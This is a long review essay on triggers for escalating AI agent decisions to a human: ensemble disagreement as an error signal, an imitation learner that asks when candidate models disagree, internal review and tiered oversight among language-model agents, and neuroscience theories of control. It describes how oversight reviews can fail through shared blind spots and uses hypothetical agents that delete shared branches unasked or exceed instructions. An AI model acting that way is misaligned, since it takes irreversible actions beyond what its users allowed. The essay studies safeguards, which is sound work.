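In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that how often two models disagree sometimes shows roughly how often they are wrong. They trained pairs of image classifiers with the same architecture and counted how often the two gave a new image different labels. Two classifiers that each mislabel 10% of images could disagree on anywhere from 0% of images, if they make identical mistakes, to 20%, if they never get the same image wrong. In practice, the disagreement rate was close to the error rate. When the networks had different starting weights and separate training images, the average error was 33.6% and the average disagreement was 34.8%. When only the starting weights differed, the figures were 33.7% and 30.7%.

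Jiang and colleagues trace this to calibration, which means that predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. Imagine training the same network a great many times and collecting all the images that a share q of these runs label "cat" and the rest label "dog". The runs as a group are calibrated if a share q of those images really are cats. Two randomly chosen runs disagree on such an image if one picks "cat" and the other "dog":

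$$\text{disagreement} = q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

A randomly chosen run mislabels the cats with probability 1 − q and the dogs with probability q. Since cats make up a share q of the images,

$$\text{error} = q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

For example, suppose there are 100 images, and for each one 80% of the runs answer "cat" and the rest answer "dog". Two runs disagree on 32 images on average. If 80 of the images really are cats, a single run mislabels 16 cats and 16 dogs on average, for a total of 32 errors. If only 60 are cats, it mislabels 12 cats and 32 dogs, for a total of 44 errors, but two runs still disagree on only 32 images.

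The equality between disagreement and error holds across the whole set of images, but not necessarily for each one. Earlier, Nakkiran and Bansal found many images with more disagreement than error and many with less, and the differences roughly canceled out. Calibration would still make images that split the runs a good place to look for errors. A single run would be wrong half the time on images that divide the runs evenly, but only about 2% of the time on images where 99% of the runs agree.

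Calibration at q = 1 requires that whenever every run labels an image "cat", the image is a cat. The theorem therefore rules out unanimous mistakes by assumption, even though these are the failures that a disagreement alarm can't catch.

The finding also suggests that the networks' errors are not independent. Suppose that two networks each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong and disagree on 10%. They must then both be wrong on 5%. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on 18% and both be wrong on only 1%. So when the disagreement rate equals the error rate, each network shares half of its mistakes with the other.

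Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argue that the theorem is of little practical use. Checking that the ensemble is calibrated on new data requires correct labels for that data, and anyone who has those labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues accepted this and added the caveat to their published version. Kirsch and Gal also show that the calibration assumption is so strong that the conclusion follows almost immediately, because the disagreement rate is just the error rate that the ensemble itself predicts.

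They trained 25 networks on one set of images, then tested them on similar images and on a set that included pictures from another source. In both cases, calibration got worse as disagreement rose, and it was worse overall on the less familiar set. The equality is therefore least dependable when disagreement is high, which is when an operator would rely on it most. Even so, the error rate rose almost in a straight line with disagreement. I think the criticism rules out reading an exact error rate off the number of splits, but not the weaker claim that more disagreement usually means more errors.

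Kirsch and Gal add that the disagreement rate measures total uncertainty, which combines gaps in what the models have learned with ambiguity in the case itself. When the case is ambiguous, such as a badly blurred photograph, a human may be no better than the models at labeling it.

### Acting only as far as all plausible models agree

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) make asking a human part of how a system chooses its actions. Their imitator tries to act as a particular person would. It keeps a set of candidate models of that person, each weighted by how well it has predicted the person's choices so far. At each step, it considers only the models with substantial weight and finds the lowest probability that any of them assigns to each possible action. It takes each action with that probability and asks the person with the remaining probability.

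Suppose three models remain and there are two possible actions:

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Model 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The imitator takes action A with probability 0.2 and action B with probability 0.3. The remaining 0.5 is the probability that it asks the person. If any single model gives an action a probability of zero, the imitator won't take that action.

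This rule avoids the mixing that Kirsch and Gal describe. If all three models gave each of two actions a probability of 0.5, the minimums would add up to 1 and the imitator would never ask. Actions drawn from two of those models would differ half the time, but only because the person's behavior varies, and the models agree about that.

Asking also makes the next question less likely. Suppose the three models start with equal weights and the person chooses A. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the model gave to A, and after normalization the weights are 0.47, 0.40 and 0.13. The imitator drops a model when its weight falls below a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all models with higher weights. With α at 0.2, it drops Model 3. The minimums across the remaining two models are 0.6 and 0.3, so the probability of asking falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

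Such a large α is risky, though, because the imitator could easily drop the correct model after a few unusual choices. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, the imitator never drops the correct model, where w is that model's starting weight. Here that lower bound is only 40%. With α at 0.001, it is 99.7%.

The price of a small α is more questions. If θ is the probability of asking at step t and |𝒜| is the number of possible actions, then

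$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \theta_t^{\,3}\right] \le |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

The sum stays finite over an unlimited future, so questions must become rarer, although they may never stop entirely. The bound is nearly useless as a practical estimate, since it comes to about 170 billion for two actions, three equally weighted models and an α of 0.001.

A toy simulation went much better. The imitator, which had about half a million candidate models, stood in for a travel agent who chooses restaurant features for three fussy clients. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client ever quit. Clients wanted a recommendation on only three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help on roughly 4% of the decisions.

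As long as the correct model is still being considered, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the person would. Cohen and colleagues also prove that if a disaster would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge, it remains unlikely with the imitator, although their bound tightens slowly. These results are the most rigorous support for asking a human when models disagree, and they hold even when mistakes can't be undone.

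This argument depends on one of the candidates being exactly right. Suppose the person would never delete a shared branch without checking, but every candidate gives the deletion a probability of at least 0.3. The imitator then deletes the branch without asking, with probability at least 0.3. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is unrealistic in many settings, and they hope a close approximation would be enough. Nothing guarantees that any member of a panel of language models has the right view of a given action.

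### Review inside language model agents

Designers of language model agents have mostly used looser versions of the idea. Seth Herd described an early one in 2023 in *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment*. Before an agent acts on a plan, the system starts fresh copies of a language model and asks them how the plan could fail and what its worst side effect might be. Other copies estimate how likely each bad outcome is, and the system averages the estimates. If the possible harm is too severe and too likely, the system revises the plan or asks a human.

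Herd calls the review independent because the new copies took no part in making the plan, so only the plan's description can bias them. Developers would have a commercial reason to adopt it, since the same review can check whether a plan will work. But averaging discards much of the information in the reviewers' disagreement. If nine reviewers put the chance of disaster at 1% and the tenth puts it at 90%, the average is about 10%, which may fall below the threshold. Cohen and colleagues' method would give far more weight to the tenth reviewer.

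Herd acknowledges that language models have blind spots, which the reviewers may share, and that developers will be tempted to weaken a review that vetoes too many plans. An agent could also pass every review and still interpret its goals differently than its creators intended. He concludes that internal review isn't reliable enough for an agent to run unsupervised, and that outside review remains essential.

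In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built and tested a more elaborate system for medicine. It gives language models roles such as nurse, physician and specialist, and arranges them in three tiers. Each agent reports a risk level, its confidence, its reasoning and whether to escalate. A case moves up if any agent in the tier asks for it or if the tier decides on it together, although the next tier can send it back. A single dissenter can therefore start an escalation, even though the system does not score disagreement separately.

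With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, the tiered system had the best average on all five safety benchmarks. Four of them use percentages, with higher scores being safer:

| Method | Responses to medical red-teaming | Health safety questions | Ethical triage choices | Resistance to misleading images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no examples | 48.5 | 90.8 | 53.2 | 84.7 |
| Majority vote | 54.4 | 85.2 | 54.1 | 78.6 |
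| Debate between models | 60.6 | 86.0 | 55.5 | 87.4 |
| Tiered oversight | 64.6 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 90.3 |

Kim and colleagues' tiered system led on four of five benchmarks when compared with the best result that the strongest rival methods achieved with any of three underlying models. Its lead over its closest rival ranged from 0.7 points on the health questions, well within the margin of error, to 4.9 points on triage. Majority voting did worse than a single model on two of these benchmarks, so adding agents doesn't help by itself.

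Removing the first tier's agents reduced safety the most. Putting the strongest models in that tier and weaker ones above it worked about as well as using the strongest models everywhere. This makes sense for any system that escalates on request, because the experts at the top see only what lower tiers flag.

In a separate study with clinicians, expert feedback raised the system's triage accuracy from 40% to 60%. This mostly shows that doctors' input is valuable. Testing whether the trigger itself helps would require comparing it with calling in doctors on randomly chosen cases. The agents also often asked for a human when their confidence was high. When they did so with more than 90% confidence, they had usually rated the risk as high or critical, so they were asking because the case was dangerous.

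## Rival accounts of what triggers control in the brain

The medical agents that asked for a human while more than 90% confident were mostly responding to danger rather than doubt. Neuroscientists disagree over a similar distinction in the brain. Critics of conflict theory accept that the dACC becomes more active when responses conflict, but deny that it detects conflict. Some think it has learned where mistakes are likely, or that it registers surprise. Others think it estimates whether extra control would be worth the effort.

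Alexander and Vassena, in *The surprising role of anterior cingulate in motivated control*, give the example of a driver who is closing a locked car door and notices the keys on the seat. In conflict theory, the clash between the urge to finish the push and the urge to stop triggers control. Surprise is higher for a driver who has never left the keys inside before. Stopping the door has less value if another door is unlocked, because the driver can still get in and blocking this one probably isn't worth a bruised arm.

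### Learning where mistakes happen

In 2005 Joshua Brown and Todd Braver proposed that the dACC learns which situations tend to produce errors. Washington University in St. Louis' *Brain region learns to anticipate risk, provides early warnings* describes their test. Participants saw a blue or white dash that soon turned into a small arrow, and they pressed the button on the side it pointed to. Sometimes a larger arrow then appeared, which meant they had to press the other button. The later it appeared, the harder it was to switch. Brown and Braver adjusted the delay until participants made errors about 50% of the time after a blue dash and 4% of the time after a white one.

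Nobody told the participants what the colors meant. The blue dash alone still eventually increased activity in the dACC, even in people who remained mostly unaware of what it meant, and the effect grew with practice. The difference also appeared on trials with no second arrow and no mistake, where conflict theory does not obviously predict it.

A defender of conflict theory could reply that people who have learned to distrust blue get both buttons ready, which would create conflict. The scanner took one image every 2.5 seconds, so it could not neatly separate the response to the dash from the response to the arrow that followed it. But Brown and Braver simulated both their own theory and conflict theory on a computer before they scanned people to see which prediction held.

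They later widened the theory from the likelihood of an error to risk, which also includes how serious the consequences might be. *A computational model of risk, conflict, and individual difference effects* reports that people who tend to take risks lacked these anticipatory effects but showed stronger conflict effects than others. The strength of the dACC's warning signal therefore depends on both the person and the situation.

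In flanker tasks, the early scalp potential that Yeung and colleagues matched to conflict is larger when people respond slowly, although their slow responses are more accurate. This is a problem for the simplest form of the theory, because a signal that tracked only the chance of an error should be smaller on those trials.

### Surprise when an expected outcome fails to occur

Alexander and Brown (2011), in *Medial prefrontal cortex as an action-outcome predictor*, replaced error likelihood with a broader theory, the predicted response-outcome model. In this model, the medial prefrontal cortex, which includes the dACC, learns how probable each outcome of an action is. A prediction stays active until the outcome occurs. If the outcome never occurs, the leftover activity is what Alexander and Brown call negative surprise:

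$$\omega^N = \sum_i \max(V_i - r_i,\ 0)$$

Here V is the predicted probability of outcome i, and r is 1 if that outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. "Negative" means that an expected event didn't occur, whether that event would have been good or bad.

Suppose the only outcomes are a correct response and an error, and a person has learned how often each occurs. The formula then gives these values:

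| Usual error rate | Surprise after an error | Surprise after a correct response |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Errors produce a large signal when they are rare, as in most experiments, so the signal looks like error detection. But when errors are common, correct responses produce the larger signal. Alexander and Brown simulated this reversal with a 70% error rate and cite two other studies with consistent findings. Conflict theory has difficulty explaining the reversal, since correct responses should involve less conflict after the key press than errors do.

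The two theories also differ on why the potential after errors is unusually large on easy flanker trials such as HHHHH. Yeung and colleagues attributed it to late evidence that quickly activates the correct response. In Alexander and Brown's model, it reflects surprise, which is greatest on easy trials because people most expect to be right on them. Both explanations fit the finding, so it isn't evidence for one theory over the other.

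Alexander and Brown explain conflict effects as the sum of several predictions. The word "red" in green ink leads the brain to predict two responses, and two predictions produce more activity than one. An experiment that changed the flanker and arrow tasks so that participants had to respond to both signals at once provides better evidence. The two responses were no longer incompatible, yet dACC activity was similar to that in the ordinary conflict condition. In conflict theory's energy formula, responses that don't inhibit each other produce no conflict.

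Slow responses also fit this account. The longer someone takes to respond, the longer the expectation of a correct response goes unmet, so the signal is larger even though the response is more likely to be right.

Alexander and Brown fitted seven parameters to ten measurements of behavior in the arrow task, so a good match there proves little. They kept those values for most of their other simulations and fitted nothing to brain data, which makes the range of brain findings they reproduced more impressive. But the comparisons are qualitative, showing which condition should produce a larger signal but not how much larger.

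The model is a less complete account of what triggers control. It holds back a risky response because it predicts a bad outcome, before any surprise has occurred. Surprise mainly adjusts how fast the model learns. Alexander and Brown suggest that surprise could also prompt a change of strategy, but they did not simulate this. Their *A general role for medial prefrontal cortex in event prediction* (2014) extends the model to events that don't depend on a person's own actions. If the region responds to all such events, much of its activity may be unrelated to a need for control.

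### What control would gain and what it would cost

The conflict and surprise accounts don't address whether control would help. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013) made this the central question in *The expected value of control*. Botvinick and Cohen had helped create conflict theory, and they kept conflict as one of several signals that control may need adjusting, along with errors, delays, negative feedback and pain.

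Their theory starts from the observation that control is costly. People avoid tasks that require it, and within limits they will even give up rewards to do so. Shenhav and colleagues propose that the dACC estimates the net benefit of each possible control signal:

$$\text{EVC}(\text{signal}, \text{state}) = \sum_i \Pr(\text{outcome}_i \mid \text{signal}, \text{state}) \cdot \text{Value}(\text{outcome}_i) - \text{Cost}(\text{signal})$$

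EVC stands for the expected value of control. A control signal specifies both what to control, such as attention to ink color, and how strongly. The state includes the person's surroundings, motivation and the difficulty of the task. The value of an outcome includes its immediate reward and, at a discount, the best that the person can expect to achieve afterward, so an error with lasting consequences counts for more than its immediate penalty. The brain chooses the signal with the highest EVC, and the lateral prefrontal cortex is the main region that carries it out.

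To see the consequences, suppose that three trials produce equal conflict, that 2 cents would compensate for the effort of extra control, and that errors earn nothing.

| Trial | Correct without extra control | Correct with extra control | Reward (cents) | EVC without | EVC with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and well paid | 70% | 95% | 20 | 14 | 17 |
| Clear and poorly paid | 70% | 95% | 4 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
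| Blurred and well paid | 50% | 52% | 20 | 10 | 8.4 |

Extra control is worthwhile only on the first trial. On the second, too little is at stake. On the third, concentrating harder barely improves the odds of a correct response, because the stimulus lacks the necessary information. A signal that tracked only conflict would be the same on all three trials.

Some evidence supports a role for incentives. In 2009 Kouneiher and colleagues gave people a letter task and found that dACC activity increased with the task's difficulty and with the money on offer in a block of trials. In blocks with more money on offer, activity was higher even on trials that carried no bonus, which suggests that people may set their level of control for a whole block rather than trial by trial. Activity also falls as people practice a task, and feedback causes less of it once they have found the correct response and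 only need to repeat it. Control is less useful at that point, but there is also less surprise, so this finding fits both theories.

Scanner studies had found more dACC activity on a conflicting trial when the previous trial was easy, as expected of an alarm. Sheth and colleagues recorded from single neurons in patients during surgery and found the opposite pattern. The neurons fired faster when the previous trial had also conflicted, as expected of a region that sets the level of control. Shenhav and colleagues conclude that the dACC does both jobs, though they acknowledge that they can't explain why each method reveals a different one. Because their theory can accommodate both patterns, it gains less support from either.

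### Searching elsewhere, or just taking longer

Research on foraging offers a different view of value. In 2012 Kolling and colleagues proposed that the dACC tracks the value of leaving the current option to search for a better one. In their task, people could either accept the gamble in front of them or pay to look for another.

Foraging value is easy to confuse with difficulty. Suppose the current gamble is worth 10 points and the value of searching ranges from 2 to 14. If the dACC tracks the value of searching, its activity should rise across the whole range. If it tracks difficulty, activity should peak at 10, where the options are equally good, and then fall. Both accounts predict rising activity up to 10, so an experiment that stops there can't distinguish them. Shenhav's group extended the range in 2014 and found that activity rose and then fell, as described in *Meta-Reinforcement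 Learning reconciles surprise, value, and control in the anterior cingulate cortex* (Vriens, Vassena and colleagues, 2025).

In reply, Kolling, Behrens and colleagues (2016) argued in *Multiple signals in anterior cingulate cortex* that activity in the region reflects the value of changing behavior even after controlling for difficulty, and that difficulty is only one of several signals there. Brown and Alexander extended the surprise model to the same kind of choice in *Foraging Value, Risk Avoidance, and Multiple Control Signals*. They suggested that the region learns to represent situations in which an action could be risky or turn out badly. Vriens and colleagues concluded that the foraging task can't distinguish the surprise theory from the control theory, because both reproduce the results. The value of switching is still a useful idea, since a person may need to change course even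 when there is no conflict and nothing has gone wrong.

Grinband and colleagues argued in 2011 that dACC activity reflects time on task, regardless of conflict, errors or error likelihood. People take longer over conflicting stimuli, and a scanner measures changes in blood flow that build up over seconds. A region that is simply active for as long as someone works on a trial would therefore look like a conflict detector.

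Other researchers disputed the analysis behind this conclusion. Shenhav and colleagues add that the dACC responds to the value of outcomes, which time on task doesn't explain. They cite several studies in which dACC activity was unrelated to response time or even lower on slower trials. They also cite a 2012 experiment in which monkeys chose between a small reward and a larger one that came with an unpleasant puff of air. Some neurons in an area that may correspond to the human dACC fired according to how close the two options were in value, independently of how long the monkeys took to choose. Time on task probably can't explain all of the dACC's activity, but scanner studies that ignore response times may exaggerate the role of conflict.

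### The dispute over hurried choices

Most earlier experiments had tested one theory at a time, or used tasks in which several theories made the same prediction. In *Testing competing models of dorsal anterior cingulate cortex*, Vassena, Deraeve and Alexander (2018; final version 2020) designed a task to distinguish between the theories. Participants first learned how many points each of eight images was worth, from 10 to 80. In the scanner, they saw a pair of images on each side of the screen and had 750 milliseconds to choose a side. They received the points for one of the two images on that side, picked at random, and exchanged their points for money at the end.

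The theories differ in how dACC activity should depend on the gap in value between the two sides:

| Account | Nearly equal | Moderate gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice difficulty | High | Medium | Low |
| Value of control, basic version | Low | Medium | High |
| Value of control, extended version | Low | High | Low |
| Surprise | High | Low | High |

In the basic version of the value-of-control theory, control has little value when both options offer about the same reward. The extended version adds that people don't need control when one option is obviously better. The surprise model predicts high activity when the options are nearly equal, because a person partly intends to choose each of them and either choice leaves one intention unmet. It also predicts high activity when the gap in reward is very large, because the options themselves are unusual.

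Activity in the dACC matched the surprise pattern, which forms a W when plotted from a large advantage for one side to a large advantage for the other. It also rose with surprise when participants saw how many points they had won. The W is also evidence against the time-on-task account, because activity rose again at the largest advantages, where people responded fastest.

Alexander and Vassena called this unambiguous support for the surprise model and reported that no brain region matched the control signal they had derived from the rival theory. Their conclusion goes too far. Medical Xpress' *Calculated surprise leads to groundbreaking discovery in cognitive control research* (2020) notes that several other regions also showed the W pattern, so the pattern may not reveal anything specific to the dACC. Vassena and colleagues had also conceded in 2018 that a mixture of difficulty and control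 signals might produce the same shape, but they set that possibility aside because it needed two mechanisms instead of one and would be hard to refute.

Shenhav and three colleagues objected in 2020 that Vassena's group had drawn the wrong predictions from Shenhav's theory. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* (Ritz, Frömer and Shenhav, 2026) challenged the behavioral basis of the experiment, which had appeared in its final form in 2020. Shenhav is defending his own theory, but the argument rests on the original data and others can check it.

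Vassena's group used a drift diffusion model, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold and the person responds. They predicted that people would lower the threshold for hard choices to beat the deadline. The estimated thresholds were lower on hard trials, which they took as evidence that the task required control.

Ritz and colleagues reproduced that estimate, but the model's response times were much more skewed than the real ones. They changed the model to account for participants' focus on the better image in each pair, which people gave about five times as much weight as the other. They also let the threshold depend on the total value on offer and fall steadily during each trial as the deadline approached. The falling threshold improved the fit about ten times as much as either of the other changes. In the revised model, hard choices had, if anything, higher thresholds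 than easy ones.

The original result can arise because hard choices take longer. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the threshold starts at 1 on every trial and falls by 0.1 every 100 milliseconds. An easy choice made after 300 milliseconds ends with the threshold at 0.7, and a hard choice made after 500 milliseconds ends with it at 0.5. Fitting a model with a constant threshold within each trial will then wrongly suggest that the person set a lower threshold for the hard choice.

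Ritz and colleagues also fitted a model with no value-based control, in which the two options gather support separately and inhibit each other. It matched the group's behavior better than their best drift diffusion model. They then simulated data from this model and analyzed the data with a drift diffusion model. Lower thresholds for hard choices appeared again, although the simulation had not lowered them.

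They also object in principle to setting control according to the exact values of the options. The purpose of deciding is to find out which option is better, and a brain that already knew would not need control. A workable trigger therefore has to use something available sooner, such as uncertainty or conflict. This argument helps the cost-benefit theory only by making conflict an important part of it.

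The reanalysis covers a single dataset from 22 people. It does not change the brain recordings, so the W pattern and its match with the surprise model remain valid. It does remove the evidence that the value-of-control theory had failed a fair test. Ritz and colleagues reasonably suggest that any theory in which the dACC monitors both conflict and surprise could explain the W, but conflict alone would explain only its middle peak.

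### One model for three experiments

Vriens, Vassena and colleagues had already tried to combine the theories in 2025. Their model learns which action to take and how much control, or "boost", to apply. Boost improves performance but carries a penalty, and the model uses surprise to learn when the benefit outweighs the penalty. The researchers kept the settings from earlier work and simulated three experiments that no single existing theory had explained.

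For the hurried choices, the model reproduced the W as the sum of two signals. Expected value was highest when one option was clearly better, and boost was highest when the options were close. In a memory task, people's dACC activity rose with the number of words they had to remember (one, four, six or eight), although the design kept surprise from rising with it. The model's boost also rose, but its surprise and expected value did not. In the foraging task, boost rose and then fell as searching became more valuable, because the choice was hardest in the middle.

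The memory task is the most informative of the three. Its results are hard to explain if the dACC tracks only surprise. They don't support the view that it tracks conflict itself either, since memory load can increase the need for effort without any obvious clash between responses.

The explanation of the W is less secure. In the main version of the model, boost speeds up hard choices by lowering the threshold, but Ritz and colleagues later failed to find this adjustment in people's behavior. Vriens and colleagues obtained the same W with a second model of the decision process, so the result doesn't depend on the details of drift diffusion. But their explanation mixes two signals, and Vassena and colleagues had earlier thought that kind of account hard to refute. Vriens and colleagues say that the W pattern needs replication and that no study has directly confirmed the roles they give to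 two brainstem regions.

### Three candidate triggers

Three candidate triggers for control remain: conflict, a learned prediction of error, and the value of intervening. Applying them to AI systems is only an analogy, which brain data cannot confirm. In most of these experiments, control meant that one person briefly concentrated harder, whereas an AI system that escalates gives the decision to someone else. How well a trigger works in software may not depend on whether the brain uses it.

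Conflict is the easiest signal to compute. In the branch-deletion example, a system needs only the two reviewers' verdicts, not a record of past mistakes or an estimate of the harm. But if both reviewers approve the command, a system that relies on conflict will not call a human.

A learned prediction of error could raise an alarm even then. If earlier bulk deletions on the shared server had often gone wrong, the system could treat the next one as it would treat a blue dash. But getting enough experience would be difficult. In Brown and Braver's task, one color led to errors half the time, while a serious mistake by a coding agent might occur once in thousands of actions. An alarm based on surprise would also weaken if an agent regularly exceeded its instructions. The system would learn to predict the violations, and the signal after each one would shrink, as in the table of error rates above.

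The value of intervening would justify asking about the deletion even if the reviewers had only slight doubts, because the deletion is irreversible and the user can answer in seconds. The same doubts about a variable name would not justify an interruption. But the objection by Ritz and colleagues also applies here, because a system that already knew whether the deletion was harmful would not need to ask. Otherwise, it would have to estimate the value of asking from clues that are easier to obtain, such as whether someone can undo the action and whether the reviewers disagree. Disagreement would then be one input to the decision, much as conflict is in Shenhav and colleagues' account of the brain.

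## The view that the kind of disagreement and the stakes matter more than its amount

Suppose the two reviewers split over three commands. On the branch deletion, one believes the branches exist only on the user's machine, and the other believes they are on the company's server. On a command that removes an old backup, both know what would happen, but one cares more about saving storage and the other about being able to recover lost work. On a command that renames a variable, they just prefer different names. The amount of disagreement is the same each time, but the right response differs. A program can check where the branches are, only the user can decide whether the backup is worth the storage, and the variable name isn't important enough to interrupt anyone.

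Several research groups argue that a system should treat disagreement among its sub-agents as evidence, and consider what kind of disagreement it is and how much harm a mistake could do before calling in a human.

### Noise within models and differences between them

Kirsch and Gal distinguish ambiguous cases from gaps in what models have learned. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) uses the standard terms for this distinction, calling uncertainty from chance aleatoric and uncertainty that more information could reduce epistemic. A weather forecaster who is sure that the chance of rain is 50% has aleatoric uncertainty, while one who guesses 20% from very little data also has epistemic uncertainty.

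For a group of models, the standard calculation, which *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) sets out, applies entropy to the models' probabilities instead of their votes:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{noise within models}} \;+\; \underbrace{I}_{\text{difference between models}}$$

Here M is the number of models, p_m is the prediction of model m, and p̄ is the average prediction. The difference term I is whatever remains of the total after subtracting the models' average uncertainty. With two reviewers who each estimate the chance that a command is unsafe, the formula gives these values in bits:

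| Reviewers' estimates | Total | Within | Between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 45% and 55% | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 95% and 5% | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

A bare vote between two models would be tied whether their estimates were 45% and 55% or 95% and 5%. The calculation shows that the first two estimates hardly differ, which solves the earlier problem with the blue coin. *CoE* (2026) adapts the method to written answers by first grouping those that mean the same thing. Even when the difference is large, both models may be wrong. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* gives the example of two models that confidently return different wrong answers to a factual question.

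Neither term distinguishes a factual gap from a clash of values, because both depend only on the probabilities. Estimates of 95% and 5% could come from reviewers who disagree about where the branches are, or from reviewers who agree on every fact about the backup but weigh those facts differently. A single reviewer at 50% may not know what a command does, or may know and be torn over whether the user would mind. *Knowing When to Escalate* objects to the usual label for the difference term, "epistemic", because it implies that better models would remove the disagreement. Better models would find out where the branches are, but they couldn't settle a disagreement about how much the backup matters.

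The labels also depend on what the designer varies. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that researchers read the difference term as a lack of knowledge when the answers come from different models, and as ambiguity in the input when they come from different interpretations of the question. Two reviewers who read "old branches" differently could fit either description. Some ignorance doesn't appear in the difference term. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) divides reducible uncertainty into a part that an ensemble can access and a part that it can't.

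Other critics object to dividing uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts at all. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, identified several incoherencies in the standard measures and questioned whether the two parts should add up to a total. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the two words for many distinct quantities, and that the standard measures can be very inaccurate estimates of how much uncertainty more data would remove. It proposes defining uncertainty in terms of a decision, as the loss one expects even after choosing the best available action. People who face different losses may therefore need different measures. For escalation, the relevant losses are the harm from a mistake and the burden of asking a human.

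### Similar reasons, different verdicts

Wawer and Chudziak looked for the missing information in agents' written reasons. *Knowing When to Escalate* (October 2026) reported an experiment in which five copies of GPT-5.4-Nano decided whether to keep or remove each of 1,000 items from a public hate-speech dataset. Each copy's prompt stressed a different concern: preventing harm, cultural context, community norms, free expression or the law.

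A separate model converted each agent's reasons into a list of numbers representing their meaning, and the researchers averaged the similarity across the ten pairs of agents. They counted reasons as similar if the average reached 0.72, a cut-off they had tuned on 200 other items. They counted verdicts as agreeing if at least four of the five agents gave the same one. This produced four states:

| Reasons | Verdicts | Items | Average disagreement among human annotators (0 to 1) |
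|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Agree | 197 | 0.34 |
| Similar | Agree | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Disagree | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar | Disagree | 127 | 0.81 |

The researchers call the last state convergent disagreement and consider it the state most likely to reflect a clash of values, because the agents describe the item in much the same way but reach different verdicts. One such item complained that an unnamed group had lost touch with reality and was destroying what "we" had built. The agents noticed the same features, but those concerned with harm and community norms voted to remove it, while those concerned with free expression and the law voted to keep it. Human annotators were also deeply divided. The researchers acknowledge, however, that the agents may have disagreed because they lacked context, such as which group the item meant.

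They then tested how well the four states identified the quarter of items on which human annotators disagreed most. The AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.66 for vote entropy and 0.68 for a score that measured only how much the agents' reasons differed. A classifier trained on 200 human-labeled items reached 0.73. Nearly matching that classifier without human labels is useful, but the gain over vote entropy is modest.

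The experiment's target was disagreement among human annotators, not harm. A post that every annotator considers hateful has low disagreement, so flagging it counts as a false alarm. Experienced engineers might likewise all agree that an agent should never delete shared branches without asking. A system that looked for cases that divide people would then give the deletion low priority. The experiment supports using the kind of disagreement to find contested cases, but it provides no direct evidence that this method finds unsafe ones.

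Most of the separation in human disagreement also comes from the agents' verdicts. Human disagreement averaged about 0.74 when the verdicts conflicted and 0.38 when they agreed. Among items with conflicting verdicts, it was only 0.08 higher when the agents gave similar reasons. *When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans*, a preliminary study of the same method, likewise found that differences in reasons alone predicted human conflict only weakly.

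The results depend on the prompts too. When all five agents had the same prompt, the method lost its advantage over the score based on differing reasons. It kept that advantage when Claude 4.5 Sonnet or MiniMax M3 replaced the original model and the prompts still differed. A designer who leaves a relevant concern out of the prompts could therefore miss the conflicts it would have revealed.

Knowing the kind of disagreement is useful only if it changes what the system does next. In *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) propose a default response based on whether the sub-agents' reasons and verdicts match. If both match, the system decides automatically. If only the verdicts match, it still decides automatically but preserves the different explanations. If only the reasons match, it calls a human. If neither matches, it seeks more context or another round of discussion.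 High risk or a legal requirement overrides these defaults and sends the case to a human, while the system may decide for itself if risk is low and review is expensive.

Their check on 600 items did not test this policy. The version they evaluated found 84.5% of the items that most divided people, and 40% of the items it flagged were among these, compared with 33% for random flagging. These figures imply that it flagged about 70% of all items, whereas only 76 of the 600 had similar reasons and different verdicts.

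The system decides automatically when the agents' reasons and verdicts both match, a default that looks doubtful even on the paper's own data. In the larger experiment, those items divided people much more than items on which the agents reached the same verdict for different reasons (0.59 against 0.34). The gap is uncertain because there were only 41 items with matching reasons and verdicts. Still, five copies of one model that give the same reasons may just share an assumption.

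### Disagreement on questions with a right answer

*DISCOUQ* (Jiang, 2026) also examined written arguments, but used them to predict whether the majority's answer was correct. Five copies of Qwen3.5-27B, prompted to reason in different styles, answered 2,750 factual and reasoning questions. When they disagreed, the same model reread their arguments and scored features such as how much evidence the two sides shared, how strong the minority's argument was, whether it added new information and how confident the majority sounded. It also judged whether the arguments diverged early or only at the conclusion. A simple statistical model then combined these scores with the vote to estimate the probability that the majority was right.

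The average AUROC was 0.802, compared with 0.770 for counting votes and 0.791 for a single model that read all five answers and gave its own. The larger benefit was more accurate probabilities. Predicted and actual accuracy differed by 3.6 percentage points on average, against 8.4 for vote counts and 9.8 for the single model. A system that weighs the chance of a mistake against its consequences needs probabilities that accurate.

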